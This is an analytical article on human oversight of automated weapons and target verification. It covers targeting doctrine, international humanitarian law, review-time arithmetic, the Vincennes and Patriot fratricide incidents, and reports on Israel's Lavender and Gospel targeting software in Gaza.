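# Human Oversight and Target Verification in Machine-Directed Weapons

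## What must be checked before an attack, and how long there is to check it

Target verification means checking, before and during an attack, that the person or object under attack is a lawful military target. Military analysts, lawyers and commanders have long done this by comparing imagery, intercepted communications and reports from the ground. Software now does part of it. Some programs search surveillance data and propose or rank targets for people to approve, and some weapons select what they hit without further human involvement. Both can produce targets faster than people can examine them. Much of the dispute over such systems is therefore about how much checking still happens when commanders are in a hurry, who is responsible for a strike when nobody can reconstruct why a machine chose its target, and whether machines could judge the danger to civilians as well as people do.

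The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes these weapons by the fact that the user does not choose the specific target. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline of a type of military vehicle. The definition includes weapons without any artificial intelligence (AI), such as landmines, but excludes missiles that steer themselves towards an object somebody has already chosen.

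A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets while a person formally decides on the attack. The ICRC does not count such software as an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision, even if the software's output feeds a weapon directly. The quality of that decision does not affect the classification.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

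The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the US military's targeting procedure as a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives; staffs develop and rank targets; planners work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect; the commander approves a list and assigns forces to it; units plan and carry out the missions; analysts assess the results. The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) uses nearly the same sequence but adds "exploit" before the assessment, and software can be used at every step.

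| Step | What people have to do | Where software can act |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something that may be a target | Search imagery and signals; flag or rank candidates |
| Fix | Confirm what it is and exactly where it is | Classify the object; combine sensor readings into a position |
| Track | Keep it under observation | Follow it between images or sensors; warn when contact breaks |
| Target | Check law and restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, decide | Compare the location with no-strike lists; model blast and damage; recommend a weapon |
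| Engage | Give the order, strike, watch for changes | Guide the weapon; in an autonomous weapon, select the object and trigger the strike |
| Assess | Estimate the damage and decide whether to strike again | Compare images from before and after |

Most of the checking falls under "fix" and "target". "Fix" should produce positive identification, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as an identification based on observed characteristics of the target, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. "Target" begins with validation, in which staff confirm that the target serves the commander's objectives, that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may fight), and that no other restriction applies. Staff also produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. A decision-support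 system can help with all of this while a person still makes the decision. An autonomous weapon selects the particular object after activation, so people must do any validation beforehand, and for a type of object rather than the specific one the weapon will hit.

How long the checking takes depends heavily on how much was prepared beforehand. In deliberate targeting, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it, analysts open an electronic folder on a possible target, fill it in through three stages of increasing detail and send it to a validation board, all before anyone schedules a strike. During the mission, the crew and their controllers mainly confirm decisions that others made earlier, though they may still change or cancel them. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours, and shortens all these steps. An aircraft that carries both sensors and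 weapons can go from finding a target to engaging it on its own, with what the Joint Chiefs' doctrine calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Allies disagree about when identification must happen. Italy attached a reservation to the NATO doctrine, stating that dynamic targeting is the only case in which positive identification always belongs to the execution phase, so planned targets may be identified earlier.

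Under American doctrine, commanders may also weigh speed against risk to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that in a major campaign, a commander may be able to accept more risk to civilians to strike an enemy's weapons of mass destruction sooner. In a limited operation, the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about military AI usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither. Outlook India (2026), in a survey of how major militaries use AI, notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories. They are also poor guides to how much a person examined before approving or stopping an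 attack, because they describe only the power to do so.

In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described an interceptor drone built to bring down Shahed-type attack drones. Outlook India, citing the ministry, reports that the operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target. This counts as having a human in the loop whether the operator watched the incoming aircraft for several minutes or clicked on a symbol that had appeared a second earlier.

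Close-in weapon systems, the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, have a human on the loop, meaning that a crew member supervises and can break off the attack. But a missile may arrive too fast for the supervisor to study it. In that case, the useful human check happened earlier, when someone judged that the surrounding air and sea were clear enough to switch the gun to automatic.

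Once soldiers have laid a mine, nobody approves the explosion or can call it off, so the human is out of the loop. But the 1996 rules on mines, as the ICRC summarises them, include fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stays live. An engineer who surveys an empty field and fences it may well have thought harder about civilians than the drone operator who clicked on a symbol. Mines have nonetheless done enormous harm to civilians, largely because armies often laid them without such precautions, and most states have since banned anti-personnel mines.

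Decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition, but the ICRC worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. It expects this bias to be worst under time pressure, when users may approve every attack based on the software's output without verifying the target.

### The legal duties

The principle of distinction in international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and so are soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless.

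An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A school does not, but troops can turn it into a military objective by taking up position in it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that it may cease to be one when they leave. The verifier therefore has to establish how an object is being used as well as what it is, and a building's label may be months out of date even if it was correct when applied.

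Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. The comparison is based on what is expected at the time of the decision. The ICRC interprets civilian harm to include harm beyond the blast that the attacker could reasonably foresee, such as harm caused by damage to services civilians depend on.

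Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns these principles into specific duties. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) counts seven, of which two matter most for verification. First, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Second, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate. The duty to check therefore continues after approval. The ICRC concludes from this that attackers must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

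"Feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military. Whether those circumstances include haste the attacker caused is a separate question. The article sets no minimum review time and no required percentage of certainty. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that lawyers are wrong to imagine one fixed threshold that a target either meets or fails, because targeting does not work that way in practice. Having no fixed minimum gives commanders room to act in an emergency, but it also makes it hard to show afterwards that a particular review was too short.

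If doubt remains, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use.

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol; Russia and Ukraine are. The non-parties are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law contains rules on distinction and proportionality, a duty to do everything feasible to verify targets (Rule 16) and a duty to cancel or suspend attacks (Rule 19). The study is an interpretation of state practice and is not itself binding, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that applicable customary law binds the United States, and they list distinction and proportionality among the principles that govern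 every targeting decision. The Protocol and customary law may differ on what is required when a target's status is in doubt. The ICRC words the general rule as a duty to assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack and attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol, so a state outside the treaty can argue that it need only make the assessment.

Lawyers also disagree about who must do the checking. The ICRC reads Article 57 as addressed to human beings, who may use machines for technical tasks but must determine for themselves that an attack is lawful. The opposing reading is that the article requires an analysis but does not require a human to complete it, so a sufficiently capable machine could one day satisfy it. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can assess anything.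 The commander must therefore be satisfied in advance about every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation. States and scholars disagree about when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, verification is close to impossible for a weapon that loiters over a city for hours, which is why the ICRC wants such weapons used only where there are no civilians.

### The arithmetic of review time

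Since the law sets no minimum, the time available for each target depends on staffing and on the number of targets. Review time is the working time that a human reviewer can spend on one proposed target, and on average it comes to:

review time = reviewers × working seconds ÷ targets

Suppose a hypothetical headquarters has 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, and software gives them 1,000 targets per shift. Together they have 240 working hours, or 14.4 minutes per target, assuming no time lost to meals, meetings or computer faults. If the commander wanted four hours of review for each target, the headquarters would need about 333 reviewers to check all 1,000, and the original 20 could check only 60 per shift. If faster software produced 2,000 targets per shift, the 20 reviewers would have 7.2 minutes for each, even if nobody had ordered them to be less careful.

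The result is an average under simple assumptions, and real headquarters depart from them, partly because analysts prepare some targets in advance. If they had already built full folders on 600 of the 1,000 targets, and each of those needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed, the remaining 400 would get 28.5 minutes each. Critics who divide a day's strikes by a day's staff can therefore understate the human work if much of it was done weeks earlier. A sensible commander would also put more effort into some targets than others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting by the intelligence agencies optional because vetting every target would strain the analysts and draw them away from the targets most likely to be misidentified.

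Several people may also examine one target. According to Outlook India, Israeli military analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. If the 20 invented reviewers had to fill all three roles for every target, each role would get 4.8 minutes per target. With 20 people in each role, each target would get 43.2 minutes in total. A published review time therefore means little unless the reader knows whose time it includes. If the second and third reviewers read only the summary that the first one read, instead of returning to the original imagery, one early error can get past all three.

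Finally, the formula omits the age of the information. It measures how long somebody looked, but not how long ago. A four-hour study that ended on Monday may be worth less on Thursday than a two-minute look at live video just before release, if a family has moved into the building since Monday. Preparation therefore saves time at the moment of attack only if somebody checks again, and a large stock of prepared targets needs many fresh checks. With an autonomous weapon, the gap between the last check and the strike runs from activation to impact, and during that time the user may not know which object to check.

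## Air defence crews with seconds to decide: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

A crew under missile attack cannot add reviewers or engage fewer targets, as a headquarters planning air strikes can, because the enemy chooses how many missiles to fire and when. This is the best argument for letting machines fire without human approval. In 1988 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to send one of the Navy's most advanced air-defence cruisers to the Persian Gulf by pointing to Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missile. A crew on shore could launch a Silkworm at a few minutes' notice, and it would reach a ship in seconds. Hesitating could kill everyone on board, and shooting down a real missile rarely endangers civilians.

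The record of the US Army's ground-based missile defence system, Patriot, supports the argument. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. This was not the hardest test, because the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. Still, the Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

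The argument holds only if the approaching object is a weapon. A crew that mistakes a Dubai-bound airliner for a fighter will feel under a deadline even though the airliner poses no threat.

### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system supplied information and the captain, Will Rogers, decided whether to fire, so there was a human in the loop.

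Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the data Aegis held on each aircraft and the buttons many of the operators pressed. The table follows the timeline in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Times are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded about Flight 655 | What the crew reported or did |
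|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor has looked for it in the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; civilian-type transponder code only | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; others repeat "F-14" |
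| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in the minute, Rogers hears that it is descending |
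| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the first missile hits 38 seconds later |

The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. It had been firing at them since 06:43, and the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. When a round jammed in one gun, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where Rogers and his team were working. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft shared. Flight 655 was also 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, so checking the schedule did not identify it as an airliner.

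The F-14 report came from a misleading read-out. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, while only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. The area his equipment was checking did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far.

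From about 15 miles out, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on information about aircraft, kept reporting that the contact was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. By the end he was shouting. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused range with altitude, or that others had heard his ranges as altitudes. Navy medical specialists instead attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the coordinator, under stress and convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

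Rogers's principal adviser on air defence could have caught the mistake, because the correct altitude was on the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude. The officer responsible for coordinating the ship's air defence had little experience in the post, and in the last minute he repeatedly pressed "engage" when Aegis required him to select a weapon.

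Senior officers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal". But Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way, because it would still have been an assumed enemy that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings.

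If Crowe was right, better data would not have been enough, because the crew began by assuming the aircraft was hostile and needed evidence that it was not. Additional Protocol I, to which the United States is not a party, requires nearly the opposite in cases of doubt. The airliner's pilot also had few ways to show that the aircraft was civilian. He was probably too busy with take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and some of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an Iranian fighter.

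The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Her captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much against a ship. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight. The aircraft was not heading for the Sides, so the comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, but it shows that the available data could support the correct conclusion.

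According to Fogarty, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Crist put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. Rogers was under pressure partly because Bandar Abbas was only 47 miles away and partly because of the gun battle. But the deadline came from the belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Iran's air-launched Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and Rogers expected his own missiles to be less effective inside 10 miles.

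### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but on the night of 22 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

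Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world. As the Tornado began to descend towards its base, its flight path matched these criteria. The battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They checked for an IFF reply, received none and fired. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

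A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification and the attack. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure. The cockpit instruments may not have shown the fault. Ground staff had checked the transponder before take-off, yet the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure would presumably have stopped Mode 1 replies as well.

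The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms. This training had taught them something very like automation bias, which experiments have since examined in many settings. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

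US Central Command's investigation also concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, and it attributed Patriot's misidentification of the aircraft to the transponder failure (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules, the classification criteria and the training among eight contributory factors. The British board's explanation seems better, because transponders fail, and a system that may treat a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed as a missile needs some other protection.

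On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. The centre then ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to launch status, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If both batteries were using the same software and criteria, the second report added little evidence, though it may have looked like confirmation. Central Command's published summary did not explain why either battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile.

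*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that this summary took more than 20 months to appear. Fogarty signed his report 25 days after the Vincennes fired. He had good tapes, and most of what he needed belonged to his own country's armed forces. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* records that the British inquiry took 12 months, partly because investigators had trouble obtaining American technical data in a format British systems could use.

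### Different mistakes, similar causes

The Vincennes's central computer had the correct altitude and transponder code, but crew members passed on incorrect information. In the Tornado case, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. The first case may seem to call for more automation and the second for less.

However, the Aegis equipment had helped to cause the human errors. The IFF read-out could attach one aircraft's reply to another if the operator forgot to adjust it, and the main display did not show the most important fact. The Patriot crew made the decision themselves, but they had only a minute and no second source to check against the screen. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot losses to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents. CNAS (2017), a Washington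 think tank, likewise attributes the Patriot losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Its comment introduces an account of Patriot by John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence.

Both crews also used equipment designed for a different kind of war. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, but more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

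Those figures show how a system can be very accurate and still dangerous. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But of the eleven objects that Patriot engaged, nine missiles and two aircraft, nearly one in five was on its own side. The second ratio matters more to the crew, who have to judge whether a particular alarm is real. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare mistakes make up a significant share of the alarms, so telling the crew to trust the system is much worse advice than it would be during a barrage.

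### What the investigators wanted changed

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and find a way to make the IFF read-out follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise with drones flying like airliners among simulated attackers. Crowe asked for displays that would separate crucial information from the rest. Crist ordered a correction to the local guidance under which crews labelled every aircraft coming from Iran an assumed enemy. This may have been the most important change, since that label was in place before anyone had made a mistake. Whether or not operators generally absorb the blame for their systems, neither the Vincennes crew nor the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 was formally punished. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the Vincennes investigation but directed that an administrative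 censure be withdrawn, and Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18.

The Tornado board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the aircraft's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every crew should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of failure. In May 2004, the Ministry of Defence said the changes were under way. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4. Training exercises had already shown that Mode 4 worked badly, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

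The Board wanted "more operator involvement and control" instead of operators watching and trusting a largely automatic process, and it recognised that this would require new software, displays and training. These changes matter because operators can have full control over whether to fire and still fire in error, as Rogers did when he shot down Flight 655. The Patriot crew would probably still have fired if they had only had to press one more button to confirm the label on their screen. They needed reasons to doubt the label, which a link to headquarters or experience of false alarms could have given them, and enough time to act on that doubt.

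The problem recurred in December 2024, when another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic, and a Houthi response that came earlier than the crew had expected.

### Why missile defence is a poor guide to targets among civilians

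An incoming ballistic missile is among the easiest targets to verify. It is military by nature, nobody is aboard, and its speed and path are unlike those of any airliner. Even so, the Patriot system misclassified a fighter aircraft as a ballistic missile. On the ground, whether a house or a person is a lawful target often depends on what is happening inside the house or what the person is doing, and a sensor that measures shape and movement may not detect either.

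The crew of the Vincennes and the battery that shot down the Tornado also treated the absence of a reply as a sign of danger. That makes some sense in the air, where friendly aircraft carry transponders and pilots have radios, but a family in an apartment has no transponder to reply with. Software that treats missing information about people as suspicious will tend to flag those it has the least data on.

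The proportions are also often worse on the ground. Suppose a city of one million people contains 5,000 fighters, and a program flags 95 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the civilians. It would flag 4,750 fighters and 4,975 civilians, so more than half of the people on its list would be civilians. These numbers are invented, but Patriot crews faced the same problem among 41,000 friendly sorties.

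When staff have only a few minutes to examine each building on a target list, it is usually because their own side has decided how many to attack, not because the enemy has forced the deadline. Most of those buildings will still be there tomorrow. Some strikes are more urgent, since troops under fire may need one within minutes and a person being targeted may be about to move. Waiting may then mean losing a military opportunity, which is a real loss, but an air defence crew that waits may let a missile hit its ship.

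Missile defence also gives its users unusually good evidence of whether it worked. Enough other sensors observed eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements for the Board to call them successes. After a strike on a house, a drone can confirm that the house was destroyed, but finding out whether the people inside were fighters requires knowing who they were, which the attacker needed to establish before the strike.

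## Lavender and the Gospel: target lists produced by software in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 240 captive. The Israeli bombing campaign that followed was much faster than earlier ones. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published that November, the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. It had struck 103 to 122 targets a day in the 2014 war and about 136 a day during the 11 days of fighting in 2021. Intelligence officers who served in those two operations said that even at that slower pace, the air force ran out of targets of military value within three weeks.

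The Israeli military did not run out of targets in 2023, and software seems to be a large part of the reason. Former and serving officers have described three programs. All three count as decision-support systems because an officer authorised the attacks.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to strike, including the homes of suspected militants. In November 2023 the Israeli military said that the Gospel used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and a senior intelligence official claimed that the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and little to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI produced 100 a day in 2021. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December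 2023, and quoted critics who called the system unproven at best.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes Lavender as a program that scores almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looks for the same characteristics in everyone else's data. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of the characteristics a similar machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The book does not mention Lavender, so its examples may not match the characteristics Lavender uses. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the output "algorithm-informed suppositions" about who belongs to Hamas. Officers choose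 a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

The third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks listed people and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing.

### Who described the systems, and what nobody outside can check

The November 2023 report drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and the Lavender report on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these targets. All were anonymous. +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, openly oppose Israel's occupation, and they chose which testimony to print. But they included officers who defended Lavender, and others who said that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and moves fighters in ambulances. The Guardian also covered Lavender, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with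 the newspaper, so the Guardian's sources should not be counted as a second set of witnesses.

The best supporting evidence that does not depend on anonymous officers is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In footage that +972 obtained, he described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. They had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people made the decisions.

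The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another said that loose limits on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. According to +972, approval to adopt Lavender's lists automatically came about two weeks into the war, which is hard to reconcile with the first officer's dates. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. They would need at least the training data and a record of which marks led to strikes.

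### The figures and the Israeli reply

| Reported figure | Who gave it | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Four of the six officers; one called it the peak and said the number moved with the threshold | There is no such kill list |
| About 20 seconds to review a junior suspect, often only to confirm that he was male | One senior officer, "B.", about his own work; others also described the male-only check | An analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful |
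| About 10 per cent of marks wrong | Several officers, citing a manual check of several hundred marked people | It uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits; B. said his fell from 15 to five and later rose again | Officers weigh military advantage and civilian harm for each target |
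| More than 100 civilian deaths permitted for a senior commander | Several officers, about particular strikes | It does not attack when the expected harm is excessive |

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the military's statement in full. The military said that some of the claims are baseless and that others reflect a misunderstanding of its directives and the law. It described Lavender as "not a system, but simply a database" that cross-references intelligence to keep information on militants up to date, and said it is not a list of confirmed militants whom the military may attack. According to the statement, information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's additional restrictions.

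On civilian harm, the military said that its procedures require an individual assessment for each target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that commanders judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, not by its results. It called unguided bombs standard weapons that trained pilots can deliver precisely, and said that a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. It accused Hamas of systematically using civilians as human shields by placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN buildings. The military also said that its policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war and that it examines exceptional incidents. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

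Much of this describes what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts can be true, because an army may order every analyst to examine targets independently while analysts in one of its target rooms only listen for a man's voice.

However, the accounts conflict on two points. A fixed number of permitted deaths for all junior militants would be the kind of assessment by category that the military says it does not make. A year before the military denied using software to predict who is a militant, Colonel Yoav described a program that scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Such a score is a prediction in any ordinary sense of the word. The military could answer that he was talking about 2021, or that his program suggested names and analysts identified militants, but its statement includes neither argument.

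### Why 20 seconds?

B. said he reviewed dozens of targets a day at 20 seconds each. If he reviewed 50, the checks took about 17 minutes in total. A 12-hour shift would have allowed 14.4 minutes for each. He no doubt had other work, and the estimate of civilian harm was a separate step, so the 20 seconds was not all the human time that went into a strike. But if his account is right, the number of targets does not explain why the check was so short.

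The officers gave a different reason. Once a sample had shown that Lavender was usually right, they no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. One officer defended this by saying that junior militants, unlike senior commanders, were not worth an analyst's time. The remaining check relied on the assumption that neither group's military wing includes women, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. Finding a woman should also have made the officers doubt the men on the list, because a militant who had passed his phone to his wife could as easily have passed it to his brother, and the check could not catch that.

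### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

If 10 per cent of 37,000 entries were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants, and checking the target's sex would remove only the women among them. If a tenth of those 3,700 were women, which is a guess, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330 men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

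These people were wrongly marked but not necessarily killed, and nobody has published how many marked people Israel attacked. The figure of 3,700 is also imprecise. If the sample contained 400 people, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,600 to 4,800. More seriously, B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. This would add people whom the program rated as less likely to be militants. They should be wrongly marked more often than the rest, and a sample taken at a higher threshold doesn't measure their error rate.

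The result also depends on what the staff checking the sample counted as correct. According to +972, they looked for an "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the checkers also counted such people as correct, more than 10 per cent of the list may have been legally civilians.

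A test described as "90 per cent accurate" can also produce a list made up mostly of people who are not militants. Suppose a population of one million adults includes 20,000 militants, and a test has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the militants and clears 90 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 18,000 militants and wrongly flag 98,000 of the 980,000 other people, so only about 16 per cent of those on the list would be militants. Its maker could still truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate, because it would give the right answer for 900,000 of the million people.

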